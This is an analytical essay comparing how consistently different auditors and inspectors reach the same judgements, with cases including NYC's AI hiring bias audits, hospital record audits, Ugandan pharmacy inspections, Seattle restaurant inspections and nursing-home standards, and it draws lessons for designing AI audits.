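The auditors' agreement on the arithmetic is less useful if the formula measures the wrong thing. For scoring tools, every auditor has to count who scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 / 15, or 0.33. All the auditors would still report 1.00, because the formula doesn't use the employer's cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

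Even a correct impact ratio needs interpretation. Two of the tools in the sample looked for signs of cheating in applicants' tests, so being "selected" was bad for the applicant. For these tools, a group with a high impact ratio is worse off, and a reader who applied the four-fifths rule in the usual way would draw the wrong conclusion.

### One problem or seventeen

Enforcement of the law also allows a rare comparison between two reviewers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17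 potential problems.

Both reviewers looked at published documents from the same companies, so this is close to a same-record comparison, but they probably applied different criteria. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office about possible violations. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise interprets the difference as a sign that the department's review criteria had gaps and that it didn't check all of the law's requirements.

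The documents may also have changed between the two reviews. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. If the state auditors looked months after the department did, they may have seen different versions of some audits.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the fullest description of the 17 potential violations. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits and so has an interest in how the city enforces the law. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt don't say how many fell into each category, so it is unclear how many depended on the state auditors' judgement.

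The totals are not enough to calculate agreement either, because they don't show how many companies had problems. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the department had flagged, the two reviewers agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. If the problems were at only five companies, again including the flagged one, the reviewers agreed on 28.

It is also unclear whether the department or the state auditors were right. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. However, 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office, strengthen its reviews and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.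 But it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it may look into some of them. The violations are therefore unconfirmed, and some could be the state auditors' mistakes.

The department is now better placed to test whether two reviewers would judge the same audit alike. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The department could have two people separately review the same audits with the Enforcement Workbook and record an answer for each requirement. Gerchick and colleagues have saved permanent copies of the audits they found, so both reviewers could work from identical documents.

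## Clinical record audits: three specialists with one checklist

Hospitals often audit their own work by having a clinician check patient records against a checklist and report how many fall short. Most of these audits are internal, but the task is much like a third-party auditor's, and medical researchers have more often asked several people to score the same records. Çetin and Danış did so in the emergency department of a Turkish hospital, asking whether each patient had needed a urinary catheter. This matters because the risk of infection rises with every day a catheter stays in.

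### One set of records, three rates

Nine of the checklist's ten items are valid reasons for a catheter, such as a sudden inability to pass urine, and the tenth is that no valid reason exists. A catheter is appropriate if at least one of the nine reasons applies. Three emergency specialists separately applied this checklist to the same records of 117 patients. Çetin and Danış compared the other two specialists' answers with those of the most senior specialist, but didn't assume the senior specialist was correct.

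| | Catheters judged inappropriate | Share of patients | Valid reasons ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient specialist | 1 | 0.9% | 187 |
| Senior specialist | 10 | 8.5% | 123 |
| Strict specialist | 30 | 25.6% | 107 |

The hospital could therefore have reported almost perfect practice or a serious problem, depending on which specialist it asked. The gap of about 25 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates is a more stable measure of the difference than their ratio. The highest rate is 30 times the lowest, but it would have been only 15 times the lowest if the lenient specialist had flagged two patients instead of one.

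### Why the items agreed and the verdicts didn't

Each specialist gave 1,170 answers (ten for each patient). The lenient specialist agreed with the senior one on 91.2% of them (AC1 = 0.885), and the strict specialist did so on 94.0% (AC1 = 0.925).

Some of that agreement was easy to reach because four of the valid reasons, including wound care and end-of-life care, applied to hardly anyone. Those four reasons account for 468 of the 1,170 answers, and the specialists disagreed on only six of the 468.

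The rule for reaching a verdict also matters. The strict specialist agreed with the senior one on more items than the lenient specialist did, but on fewer verdicts. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| Difference from the senior specialist | Lenient specialist | Strict specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasons ticked | 79 | 17 |
| Reasons left unticked | 15 | 33 |
| Verdicts changed | 9 | 20 |

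The strict specialist's 33 omissions changed more verdicts than the lenient specialist's 79 additions. An extra tick could change the verdict only for a patient with no valid reason, and the senior specialist found just ten such patients. Of the other 107 patients, 94 had exactly one valid reason, so omitting that one tick was enough to change the verdict.

The lenient and senior specialists' verdicts had the AC1 of 0.916 mentioned earlier for this study, even though the lenient specialist missed nine of the ten inappropriate catheters that the senior specialist found.

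### Two loosely worded items

The specialists disagreed in 126 cases about whether a given valid reason applied to a patient. Two of the nine valid reasons account for 81 of these cases.

One valid reason is the need to measure urine output every hour in a critically ill patient. The lenient specialist ticked it for 89 patients, the senior one for 74 and the strict one for 68. The form gave examples of critical illness, such as shock and sepsis, but didn't say how ill a patient had to be or how often staff had to measure urine output. For 63 patients, more than half of the total, this was the only valid reason, so each specialist's threshold had a large effect on the final rate.

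The other is neurogenic bladder, a loss of normal bladder control caused by nerve damage. The lenient specialist ticked it for 44 patients, the senior one for six and the strict one for none. The form listed stroke as a possible cause. Çetin and Danış think the lenient specialist accepted a neurological diagnosis as enough, while the others wanted evidence of a bladder problem. That is plausible, but strokes probably don't explain all 44 ticks, because at most 32 patients had a stroke recorded, 18 as the emergency diagnosis and 14 in their medical history.

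The urine item needs a severity threshold and a measurement interval, and the bladder item needs a rule on whether a diagnosis is enough. *Dynamic changes in the appropriateness of urinary catheter use*, a study of older emergency patients, used a narrower version of the bladder item, which accepted neurogenic bladder only if staff could not insert a catheter intermittently instead of leaving one in.

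Anyone who used kappa to decide which checklist items to rewrite first could choose the wrong ones. The specialists disagreed about urine output in 37 patients and about end-of-life care in only three, yet kappa was much higher for urine output (0.531) than for end-of-life care (−0.009).

### Replacing one specialist's answers

To see how much the bladder item mattered, Çetin and Danış changed only the lenient specialist's answers on it, replacing them with the senior specialist's. The lenient specialist's count of inappropriate catheters rose from one to five, and the range between the highest and lowest rates fell from 30-fold to 6-fold. Removing the item for all three specialists gave counts of 10, 15 and 30, a 3-fold range. They conclude that most of the spread came from how one specialist applied one item.

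This is true of the ratio, but the replacement only reduced the gap between the lenient and strict specialists from 29 patients to 25. The ratio fell sharply because the lowest count was so small. Replacing the answers was also bound to bring the lenient specialist closer to the senior one, so it doesn't show what training would achieve. Çetin and Danış devised the analysis after seeing the spread and present it only as a source of hypotheses.

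The study covers one hospital and three specialists, one of whom is an author. With so few people, it can't fully distinguish an ambiguous item from one person's unusual interpretation. The specialists had no calibration session or trial run, which Çetin and Danış say is typical of such audits.

Other emergency physicians have agreed much more closely. In *Assessment of Inter-rater Variability in the Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infections*, Sheele et al. report weighted kappas of 0.82 to 0.85 among three physicians who judged from patients' charts how likely an infection was. (Weighted kappa treats a near miss as partial agreement.) The catheter study therefore shows how much an audit can vary, but doesn't establish what is typical.

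### Objective and subjective items

If loose wording causes disagreement, auditors should agree more on factual items. *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* (Injeyan, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested this at a Canadian chiropractic college. Three auditors scored 24 patient files on 61 items, of which the college classed 20 as objective and 41 as subjective. Each complete scoring of the files gave 480 objective and 984 subjective answers. The auditors rescored some of the files three weeks later.

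| | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between auditors | 82% (kappa 0.59) | 70% (kappa 0.44) |
| Same auditor, second scoring | 89% (kappa 0.75) | 82% (kappa 0.63) |

The auditors agreed more on objective items than on subjective ones, though some of the difference may come from the answer options. Most objective items required a yes or no, while subjective ones also allowed "partially complete".

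The second row shows that auditors changed 11% of their own objective answers and 18% of their subjective ones. Calibration could therefore remove at most about 7 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement on objective items and about 12 of the 30 on subjective items.

The college's labels were a poor guide to how often the auditors agreed on individual items. The auditors agreed on every file for the item on palpation (examination by touch), which the college classed as subjective. They agreed only 35% of the time on whether a form for exchanging medical information was "present and complete", which the college classed as objective. Each auditor usually gave the same answer about the form the second time, so they probably had consistent but different ideas of what to look for or where to find it. Injeyan and colleagues note that "complete" had no clear definition for several items, and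 that staff sometimes filled in forms on paper and didn't scan them promptly.

*The Forensic High and Intensive Care Monitor*, a study of audits in forensic psychiatry, also found that unclear wording was the most common reason for low agreement. In that study, 42 of 69 items reached 75% agreement.

### Settling the criteria together

Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues (2020), in *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*, followed auditors at a São Paulo hospital who met every three months to agree on their criteria. There they looked at a record on a screen, held up a coloured card for each item, and discussed any differences. Over four rounds of audits, the odds of full agreement rose by about 17% per round. The odds were 27% lower when at least one auditor had missed the meeting. Such a drop in the odds would reduce the overall agreement of 71% to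 about 64%.

The effect of missing a meeting was only just statistically significant, and auditors who miss meetings may differ in other ways, such as being busier. The study also had no comparison group without meetings. Still, the result supports Çetin and Danış's recommendation to agree on the meaning of difficult items before an audit.

*Evaluating inter-rater reliability of indicators to assess performance of medicines management* (Blick, Nakabugo and colleagues, 2018) compares agreement between health supervisors in Uganda before and after the health ministry introduced clearer definitions, detailed guidelines and more training. Average agreement among teams of three rose from 57% to 72%. By the last round, agreement was 75% on simple yes-or-no indicators and 68% on those that needed sampling or calculation. This study had no control group either, and its first round covered only six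 facilities.

Agreement fell on one indicator, whether staff were using a new stock book correctly. At first the supervisors agreed completely, because most facilities hadn't received a book and the only possible answer was "not applicable". Agreement dropped to 75% once the books arrived and supervisors had to judge how staff used them.

### Pharmacy inspections in Uganda

Sekayombya, Nahamya and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, studied inspections by Uganda's drug regulator. Pairs of inspectors, one from the central level and one from a district, visited eight public health centres with a very experienced inspector whose results served as the reference. All three scored 67 measures separately. The reference inspector chose which patients, medicine labels and stock records the others examined, so the study probably understates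 how much inspectors would differ if they worked alone.

Median agreement between the central and district inspectors was 73% for objective measures and 56% for subjective ones. Each group's median agreement with the reference inspector across all measures was 71%, so a reader who saw only that figure would think the two groups equally reliable.

To be certified, a pharmacy must pass all ten critical measures and more than half of the 20 major ones. Central inspectors reached the same verdict as the reference inspector at all eight sites, but district inspectors did so at only three (37.5%). The district inspectors certified four pharmacies that the reference inspector had failed, and failed the only one that the reference inspector had certified.

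Each of the four wrong passes resulted from a single critical measure about the premises. On critical measures, which could decide the verdict under the rule, district inspectors agreed with the reference inspector less often than central inspectors did (58% against 69%). Sekayombya and colleagues suggest that district inspectors may have been more lenient because they knew how few resources the health centres had to fix problems.

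The reference inspector failed seven of the eight pharmacies, so someone who failed every pharmacy without visiting would have matched seven of the verdicts. This makes the central inspectors' perfect record less impressive. The researchers also counted missing critical measures as passes, which may have affected some verdicts. At one site, for example, the store was locked and nobody could assess the 23 measures there.

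### How a verdict rule enlarges disagreement

Suppose one inspector passes a pharmacy on all ten critical measures, and a colleague has a 5% chance of failing each one independently. The chance that the colleague fails the pharmacy is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A 5% disagreement on each measure becomes a 40% disagreement on the verdict. If the rule required only eight passes out of ten, the colleague would fail the pharmacy about 1% of the time. On the catheter checklist, a single tick is enough to pass, so one answer can also decide the verdict.

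Such rules can also hide disagreement. If a pharmacy clearly fails five critical measures, two inspectors will both fail it even if they disagree about the other five. This may be why central inspectors matched every verdict despite matching only 69% of critical measures. Verdicts are least reproducible for organisations close to the threshold, and a comparison of mostly very good or very bad organisations will make the audit look more reliable than it is.

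Counting passes instead of requiring all of them makes the verdict depend less on any one item, but a shared bias can still affect it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had an AI model mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. The model got 85 marks (4.7%) wrong. With pass marks between four and seven items, it gave the wrong verdict on 4% to 10% of answers. Nearly all its errors were too generous, so they added up instead of cancelling out. As in the catheter study, the errors were concentrated, with 25 of the 85 falling on five of the 130 checklist items.

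An average is even less sensitive to a single disagreement. The chiropractic audit converts its 61 items into a percentage, so one disagreement over a yes-or-no item changes a file's score by less than two points if every item applies. But averaging lets an organisation offset a dangerous failure with good paperwork, so regulators make some items critical. The choice of method can also affect comparisons between organisations. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review of ways to combine quality measures, found that some studies report large changes in hospital rankings when the method changes, while others report similar results across methods.

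Under the rule suggested earlier for AI audits, a single major finding fails the developer. Like Uganda's rule, it is so sensitive that two auditors could agree on 99 of 100 items and still reach opposite verdicts. A regulator could keep the rule and have a second auditor separately score only the items that can decide the result. In the Ugandan study, a correct second assessment of the ten critical measures would have caught all four wrong passes without anyone repeating the other 57.

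## Restaurant inspections in Seattle: a checklist and a peer-review experiment

The hospital in São Paulo and the health ministry in Uganda both tried to make auditors agree more, but neither had a control group. The health department for Seattle and the surrounding King County has tried two ways to do this, both of which gave researchers a proper comparison. In 2005 it put about half of its health code on a checklist. Almost a decade later, it sent half of its food inspectors out in pairs to compare their answers.

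### A checklist for half the code

Legal scholars became interested in checklists after the surgeon Atul Gawande argued in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) that they could improve complex decisions in almost any field by reminding people of things they might otherwise miss. Critics reply that inspectors with a list may tick boxes mechanically and overlook the real dangers. Nobody had rigorously tested whether checklists help in law or public policy, according to Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, but Seattle had accidentally created a good test.

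Before 2005, the inspectors had to recall every violation in the code without a list. The revised code gave them a checklist of critical violations, the ones most directly linked to foodborne illness, but they still had to recall the rest. The revision also changed the content of many items, so Ho and colleagues worked with department staff to identify 15 violations that had stayed the same in substance. Inspectors received no new training or instructions on these 15, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of the other changes.

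Simply comparing citations before and after 2005 would not be enough, because restaurants might have become cleaner or managers more demanding. Ho and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates such general changes from the items that never went on the checklist:

checklist effect = change in citations of checklist items − change in citations of recall items

Suppose inspectors cited a typical checklist item in 10% of inspections before the revision and 13% after it, and a typical recall item in 6% before and 9% after. Both rose by 3 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the checklist would be zero. If the recall item had stayed at 6%, the estimate would be 3 points. The researchers applied the same reasoning to odds instead of percentage points. They also compared the same inspectors at the same restaurants, so that a change in who inspected which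 restaurant could not be mistaken for an effect of the checklist.

The method assumes that, without the checklist, citations for critical and noncritical violations would have changed equally. This may not be exactly true, since the two kinds of violation differ in more than where they appear on the form. But something else could have hidden a real benefit only by reducing critical citations at the same time and by about the same amount.

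The data cover 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009 by 37 inspectors who worked there both before and after the revision. With 15 violations to consider each time, they had 1,426,305 chances to cite one. The checklist had no detectable effect on how often they cited violations. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that the estimates are precise enough to rule out even a moderate effect. However, the evidence comes from only 15 violations in one department, so despite the number of decisions, it is weak evidence of whether a checklist would help elsewhere.

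The department's decision to raise a violation from noncritical to critical had a pronounced effect on citations, even though the violation itself was the same. Critical violations also went on the checklist, but the checklist had no detectable effect by itself, so the new status is the more likely cause. Inspectors probably already knew the violation existed and learned from the change that it was important.

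Ho and colleagues suspect that successful checklists work because someone first simplifies the task and decides which risks matter most. This explanation is plausible and fits the result for critical status, but the Seattle data are not a direct test of simplification.

### Detection is not agreement

The checklist study measured how often inspectors cited violations, not whether two inspectors would cite the same ones. A checklist could make inspectors more consistent without changing the average citation rate. For example, if one inspector cited an item in 2% of inspections and another in 18%, and the checklist brought both to 10%, the two would become equally strict, but the study would find little or no effect. The statistical model also controls for each inspector's general strictness, which is one of the main things a study of agreement should measure.

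The result for critical status has the same limitation, because all the inspectors might have cited the violation more often and still differed from one another as much as before. It is also unclear how many of the changed decisions were correct.

The study still gives reason to doubt that a checklist will make AI audits more thorough. A reminder to test a model's safeguards adds little for an auditor who already plans to do so, and it doesn't specify how many successful attacks are too many.

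### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, then worked with the department on a randomised trial of peer review, in which inspectors assess one another's work. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes the trial as a test of whether colleagues can make one another more accurate and consistent.

Evidence from New York City suggested that restaurant inspectors needed this. Ho cites a 2009 audit of the city's inspectors, in which some gave an average of 15 violation points and others an average of 50. At the time, 28 points counted as a failed inspection. The city assigned inspectors to restaurants at random, so differences between the restaurants are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Seattle, the inspectors themselves raised the problem. Becky Elias, who managed the department's food programme, says in an interview published by Stanford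 Law School that their main goal was to build trust with one another, with restaurants and with the public.

The trial began in 2014. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to peer review and left the other half to work as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week inspecting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each restaurant separately and then discussed their differences.

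Under the rules described in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias 2017), the pair of inspectors visited full-service restaurants in an area neither normally covered and took turns leading. Choosing unfamiliar restaurants was sensible because an inspector who had previously passed a kitchen might have wanted to defend that decision.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that in 60% of joint inspections, the two inspectors cited major code items differently, even though they were looking at identical conditions. The 60% is a share of visits, not of checklist items, and one difference would presumably be enough for a visit to count.

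Agreement on individual items could have been much higher, because small disagreements add up, as they do in a pharmacy's verdict. If an inspection covered 20 major items and two inspectors had an independent 95.5% chance of agreeing on each one, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of visits. The headline figure is therefore not comparable with the item-by-item percentages from the medical record audits.

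### Disagreement about risk or about paperwork

*Two heads are better than one* (2016), a post on the department's blog, Public Health Insider, says that inspectors generally agreed about the risks in a restaurant but differed in how they recorded violations on the form. Ho and Elias also say that the inspectors agreed on food risks. But their earlier article, from 2016, reports that inspectors differed in how large they judged a risk to be and in how they interpreted the code.

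These accounts may be compatible, since two inspectors can agree that lukewarm chicken is risky and still disagree about how risky it is and whether to cite it. The difference between risk and paperwork also matters less when a missing citation can improve a restaurant's rating, and at the time of the trial the department was preparing a public rating system based on inspection results.

Disagreement between inspectors has less effect on the decision to close a restaurant. According to Public Health Insider, inspectors find a risk serious enough for closure in only about 1% of inspections, so two inspectors who disagreed about several major items would usually still agree to leave the restaurant open. Anyone who measured agreement only on closures could conclude that the inspections were highly reproducible.

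In one case, two Seattle inspectors watched a restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw, unpasteurised eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. Both recognised that the eggs were raw, but they differed over how to apply the rule.

Even a rule that looks clear on paper can require judgement, because an inspector enforcing a required warning still has to decide whether that warning is good enough. In 2010 a New York inspector cited a cocktail bar because she thought the raw-egg warning on its menu was insufficient, but the health department overruled her after complaints from bartenders and food writers. The federal government's model food code is nearly 800 pages long. One Seattle inspector had assumed that all their colleagues knew the code, and called comparing answers with them a "wake-up call".

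Joint visits probably hide some of the differences between inspectors. Ho describes Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience, who routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. If Solis led a joint visit and the slicer was dirty inside, his colleague would see the dirt too, and both would probably cite it. Working alone, the colleague might have looked only at the outside and passed the slicer.

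The Seattle trial therefore falls between a same-record comparison and a full same-site comparison. Two inspectors who visited the same restaurant separately might well disagree more than 60% of the time.

### Reluctant inspectors began to cite more

The trial's most important results come from Ho's analysis of more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the peer-review and control groups conducted alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors.

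The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so their totals moved closer to those of stricter colleagues. The table below uses invented figures for the number of violations two inspectors cite per inspection to show why it matters which inspector starts citing more.

| | Reluctant inspector | Strict inspector | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
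| Before peer review | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the reluctant inspector changes | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Both cite 17.5% more | 2.35 | 7.05 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The average rises by 17.5% in both cases, but the gap narrows only if the reluctant inspector changes more than the other. If a training programme made all inspectors proportionally stricter, they would find more violations, but the number found would depend more on which inspector visited.

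Some reluctant inspectors may have noticed problems all along but raised them with the manager instead of writing them down. The owner of a fast-food chain in Washington State told Ho that inspectors scored his restaurants very differently despite the chain's uniform safety rules. He concluded that many inspectors either had not been thorough enough or had only coached staff verbally. An inspector who works alone may never learn that a colleague would have written the problem down, but comparing two completed forms makes the difference obvious.

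Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, a review of ways to improve officials' decisions, say that the trial increased accuracy as well as consistency. This is plausible because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing more, and they had probably been leaving out real ones. But the increase could also include trivial or mistaken citations. The department would have needed a reference inspector, as in the Ugandan pharmacy study, to distinguish these from real violations.

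The fall in variation also doesn't show how often two inspectors would now cite the same items. The joint visits provide better evidence on this, because researchers can compare how often pairs disagreed in the early weeks and in the last weeks.

### Marking where inspectors have discretion

The peer-review group also held weekly meetings, which the department called "huddles". Disagreements from the joint visits showed which parts of the code caused the most confusion, and the group discussed those parts and helped develop guidance on them. Dutch healthcare inspectors have used consensus meetings with a similar aim. Seattle's meetings replaced training that consisted largely of lectures. One inspector called an earlier attempt at standardisation "torture", but several liked learning from colleagues.

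Elias gives an example exercise based on these meetings. It concerns a rule that lets restaurants keep some food without heating or refrigeration for up to four hours if they meet five conditions. For each condition, inspectors discuss what the code requires and how much discretion they have.

| Condition | What the inspector may decide |
|---|---|
| The food is a working supply or is ready to eat immediately | Nothing |
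| The restaurant has written procedures | How detailed the procedures must be |
| The food starts at the right temperature (41°F or 135°F) | How to confirm the temperature |
| The restaurant marks the food | What kind of marking is acceptable |
| Staff serve or discard the food within four hours | Nothing |

The inspectors then apply the rule to invented cases. In one, a school puts canned beans on an unrefrigerated salad bar straight from a room-temperature cupboard. The school has written procedures and throws away all leftovers after an hour, but the inspector must still record a violation because the beans did not start at the right temperature.

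In a less clear case, a restaurant cooks meat, marks it with a four-hour limit and says it discards any leftovers, but the manager can't find the written procedures. Inspectors have not found the restaurant using this rule before. Under the suggested answer, the inspector "could" mark it as compliant and ask for written procedures by the next inspection.

This answer gives inspectors more freedom than the table does, since the table lets them judge how detailed the procedures are but not excuse missing ones. The word "could" also allows one inspector to pass the restaurant and another to fail it when both are following the guidance. The department may have good reasons to allow this, such as giving a careful restaurant time to fix its paperwork, but more training on the same guidance would not remove the disagreement.

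An AI audit checklist could similarly mark where auditors have discretion. It might require the developer to test the release version of a model, but let auditors decide how to confirm which version the developer tested. If two auditors then disagreed, it would be easier to tell whether one had misread the item or both had used their discretion.

### How much the trial can show

For peer review in Seattle, inspectors made joint visits, compared forms, attended weekly meetings and received new guidance. The trial shows the combined effect of these measures, but not which of them were necessary. Knowing which were necessary matters for cost, because discussing difficult cases in a meeting costs much less than sending two people to do one person's inspection. A future trial could include a group that attends the meetings but makes no joint visits.

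The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment. Some may have cited more violations because they expected colleagues or managers to look at their work more closely. This is less of a problem in the checklist study, where the new format was incidental to a larger revision of the code and nobody was watching for its effect.

Contact between the two groups could instead have made the effect of peer review look smaller than it was. Both groups worked in the same department, so inspectors in the control group may have heard about the new guidance from colleagues and changed how they worked.

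The trial's size also supports its finding on detection better than its finding on consistency. More than 28,000 inspections can give a fairly precise average, but the precision of an estimate of variation between inspectors depends on how many inspectors there are. Half of one department's staff is a small group, so a few inspectors who changed a great deal could have strongly affected the result. Ho rightly says only that variation "appeared" to fall.

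After the 16-week intensive phase, the department made monthly or bimonthly peer review standard for all its food inspectors. Including the control group ended the comparison, so it is hard to know how long the original effect would have lasted or whether less frequent visits work as well. Ho and Elias say that substantial variation between inspectors remained. In 2017, Ho and Sherman described the trial as the only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency and called for much more study.

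The permanent programme is less demanding than the trial. Elias estimates that it raises each inspector's time for training and development from 145 to 189 hours a year, or about 7% to 9% of working time. Peer-review days take up 96 of the 189 hours, about one day a month. The department also gets some useful work from those days, because the pairs inspect real restaurants.

### Grading restaurants when inspectors still differ

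King County used the trial's results to design the public restaurant ratings it introduced in 2017. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, found that inspectors cited critical violations much more reliably than noncritical ones. The ratings therefore use only critical violations, averaged over up to four inspections. Inspectors don't always agree more on serious items, though, as the district inspectors' results in Uganda showed.

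The ratings also adjust for inspectors' strictness by comparing each restaurant with others in the same ZIP code, because the department mainly assigns inspectors by ZIP code. Suppose a strict inspector averages 10 critical points per visit in one area and a lenient inspector averages 5 in another. A restaurant with 8 points in the first area would rate as better than average, while one with 6 points in the second would rate as worse than average.

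The adjustment is fair if the difference between the two areas comes from the inspectors. If restaurants in one area really are less safe, it hides that from diners. It also can't correct for different interpretations of a rule, such as the one on raw eggs. Ashwood and colleagues still found that the adjusted ratings were much less sensitive to differences in inspectors' strictness than conventional ratings, and better at predicting future results.

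Ho and Elias report that inspectors cited fewer critical violations under the new public rating system. To find out whether restaurants had become safer, the department used a separate team of contractors, who observed food-handling risks but gave operators no report. After 18 months, the researchers found no appreciable effect of the ratings on those risks or on foodborne illness. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings had made inspectors less strict.

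Comparing inspectors with each other could easily have missed this, because they may all have become equally reluctant to cite critical violations. The contractors' observations worked as a back-check because they did not depend on the inspectors' citations and had no effect on a restaurant's rating. AI auditors may face similar pressure if a failed audit can delay a model's release, so a regulator would need some measurements from people whose findings do not decide the release.

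## Nursing homes and hospitals: detailed rules and broad standards

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) argue in *The Politics of Legalism* that adding detail to a rule that inspectors interpret differently can make them less consistent. They compared nursing-home inspections in Australia, which used a few broad standards, with inspections in the United States, which used hundreds of detailed rules.

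A rule prescribes an action in given circumstances, such as turning bedridden residents every two hours, while a standard sets a goal, such as respecting residents' dignity, and leaves the method open. People who write AI audit checklists face the same choice. They could require a developer to try 500 attacks on a model's filter before release, or require the filter to be adequate.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

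After a series of nursing-home scandals, Australia introduced 31 standards in 1987. Governments, nursing-home owners, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them. The wording was so broad that critics called the standards "motherhood statements"; one, for example, required a "homelike environment".

The United States had gone in the other direction. Owners complained that inspectors applied vague standards inconsistently, consumer groups thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators suspected inspectors of using their discretion to do nothing. All three groups wanted narrower wording, so officials kept splitting broad standards into smaller ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements. A reform cut them to 357, but a 1987 law added many more. Most inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought their total to over a thousand.

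Braithwaite and Braithwaite initially agreed with the critics. They thought nobody could rate a "homelike environment" reliably, and were embarrassed to describe the Australian standards to American regulators. Their later conclusion is somewhat more credible because they had expected the opposite.

### An independent nurse in fifty homes

The Australian study compared two simultaneous inspections of each of 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An official team of two or three inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. One of two experienced nurses inspected the home alone at the same time and could not discuss the standards with the team. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings.

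The nurse and the team gave the same rating in 84% of homes on the first standard in the list and in 88% on the "homelike environment" standard. After they compared notes, agreement on "homelike environment" rose to 94%, and the reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores rose from 0.93 to 0.96.

The nurses agreed with the teams as often on failures as on passes, so these results aren't due to the standards being easy to meet. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the ratings were "met". The nurses also picked homes with more problems than usual, which met an average of 18 standards, compared with 23 for all homes.

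The researchers also recorded the reason for each disagreement, which most same-site comparisons don't do. About half arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the rest because they had interpreted a standard differently. The nurse was more likely than the team to miss something important, probably because she worked alone.

Only two nurses did all the study's independent ratings, so other nurses might have agreed with the teams less often. Each nurse also worked with teams from a single state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspect serious inconsistencies between states. A home's result could therefore have depended on which state it was in, even if two inspectors from that state would have agreed.

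### Comparing the two countries on one measure

The American studies measured agreement differently, by how many of the recorded failures both teams had found. This is much more demanding than percentage agreement, which also counts the rules that neither team thought the home had broken.

In one American study, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes and recorded 437 failures between them. The two teams agreed on only 8% of these, or about 35. But if each home was subject to 500 rules, each team made 10,000 decisions, and the two teams disagreed on about 402. Their percentage agreement would be 96%, higher than the Australian figures of 84% and 88%.

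The Australian results can also be converted to the American measure. A home in the study failed an average of 13 of the 31 standards. With 84% agreement, the nurse and the team would disagree on about five standards. If each recorded about 2.5 failures that the other did not, they would agree on 10.5 of the 15.5 failures recorded by either, or 68%.

| Study | Homes | Time between inspections | Failures that both sides recorded |
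|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal teams | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | About 9% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |
| Australia | 50 | None | About 68% |

The Tennessee figure is also a conversion. The second team found 25% of the failures the first team had found, but recorded twice as many failures in total as the first team.

On this measure, Australian inspectors still agreed with each other more than inspectors in New York and Massachusetts, but only slightly, and there too the inspectors being compared visited at the same time. The very low American figures come from studies in which one team arrived after the other had left. Conditions in a home can change in a month, but an internal federal memorandum concluded that most of the problems the second team found had existed during the first visit. In Tennessee the gap was only one day, so changed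 conditions are even less likely to explain the result.

Different stakes may be a better explanation. In all three American studies, the checking or comparison team found more problems than the official team. Official inspectors faced the consequences of a citation, including possibly having to defend it in court, while a checking team could record whatever it saw. The Australian nurse's ratings had no consequences for the home either, but official inspections in Australia were less focused on collecting evidence for litigation, so the nurse and the official inspectors may have had more similar incentives.

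Broad standards also make some agreement automatic. Suppose one inspector sees staff leaving bathroom doors open and another sees them reading residents' letters. If there is a single standard on privacy, both inspectors fail the home on it and appear to agree. If there is a separate rule for each problem, the same observations make them appear to disagree completely.

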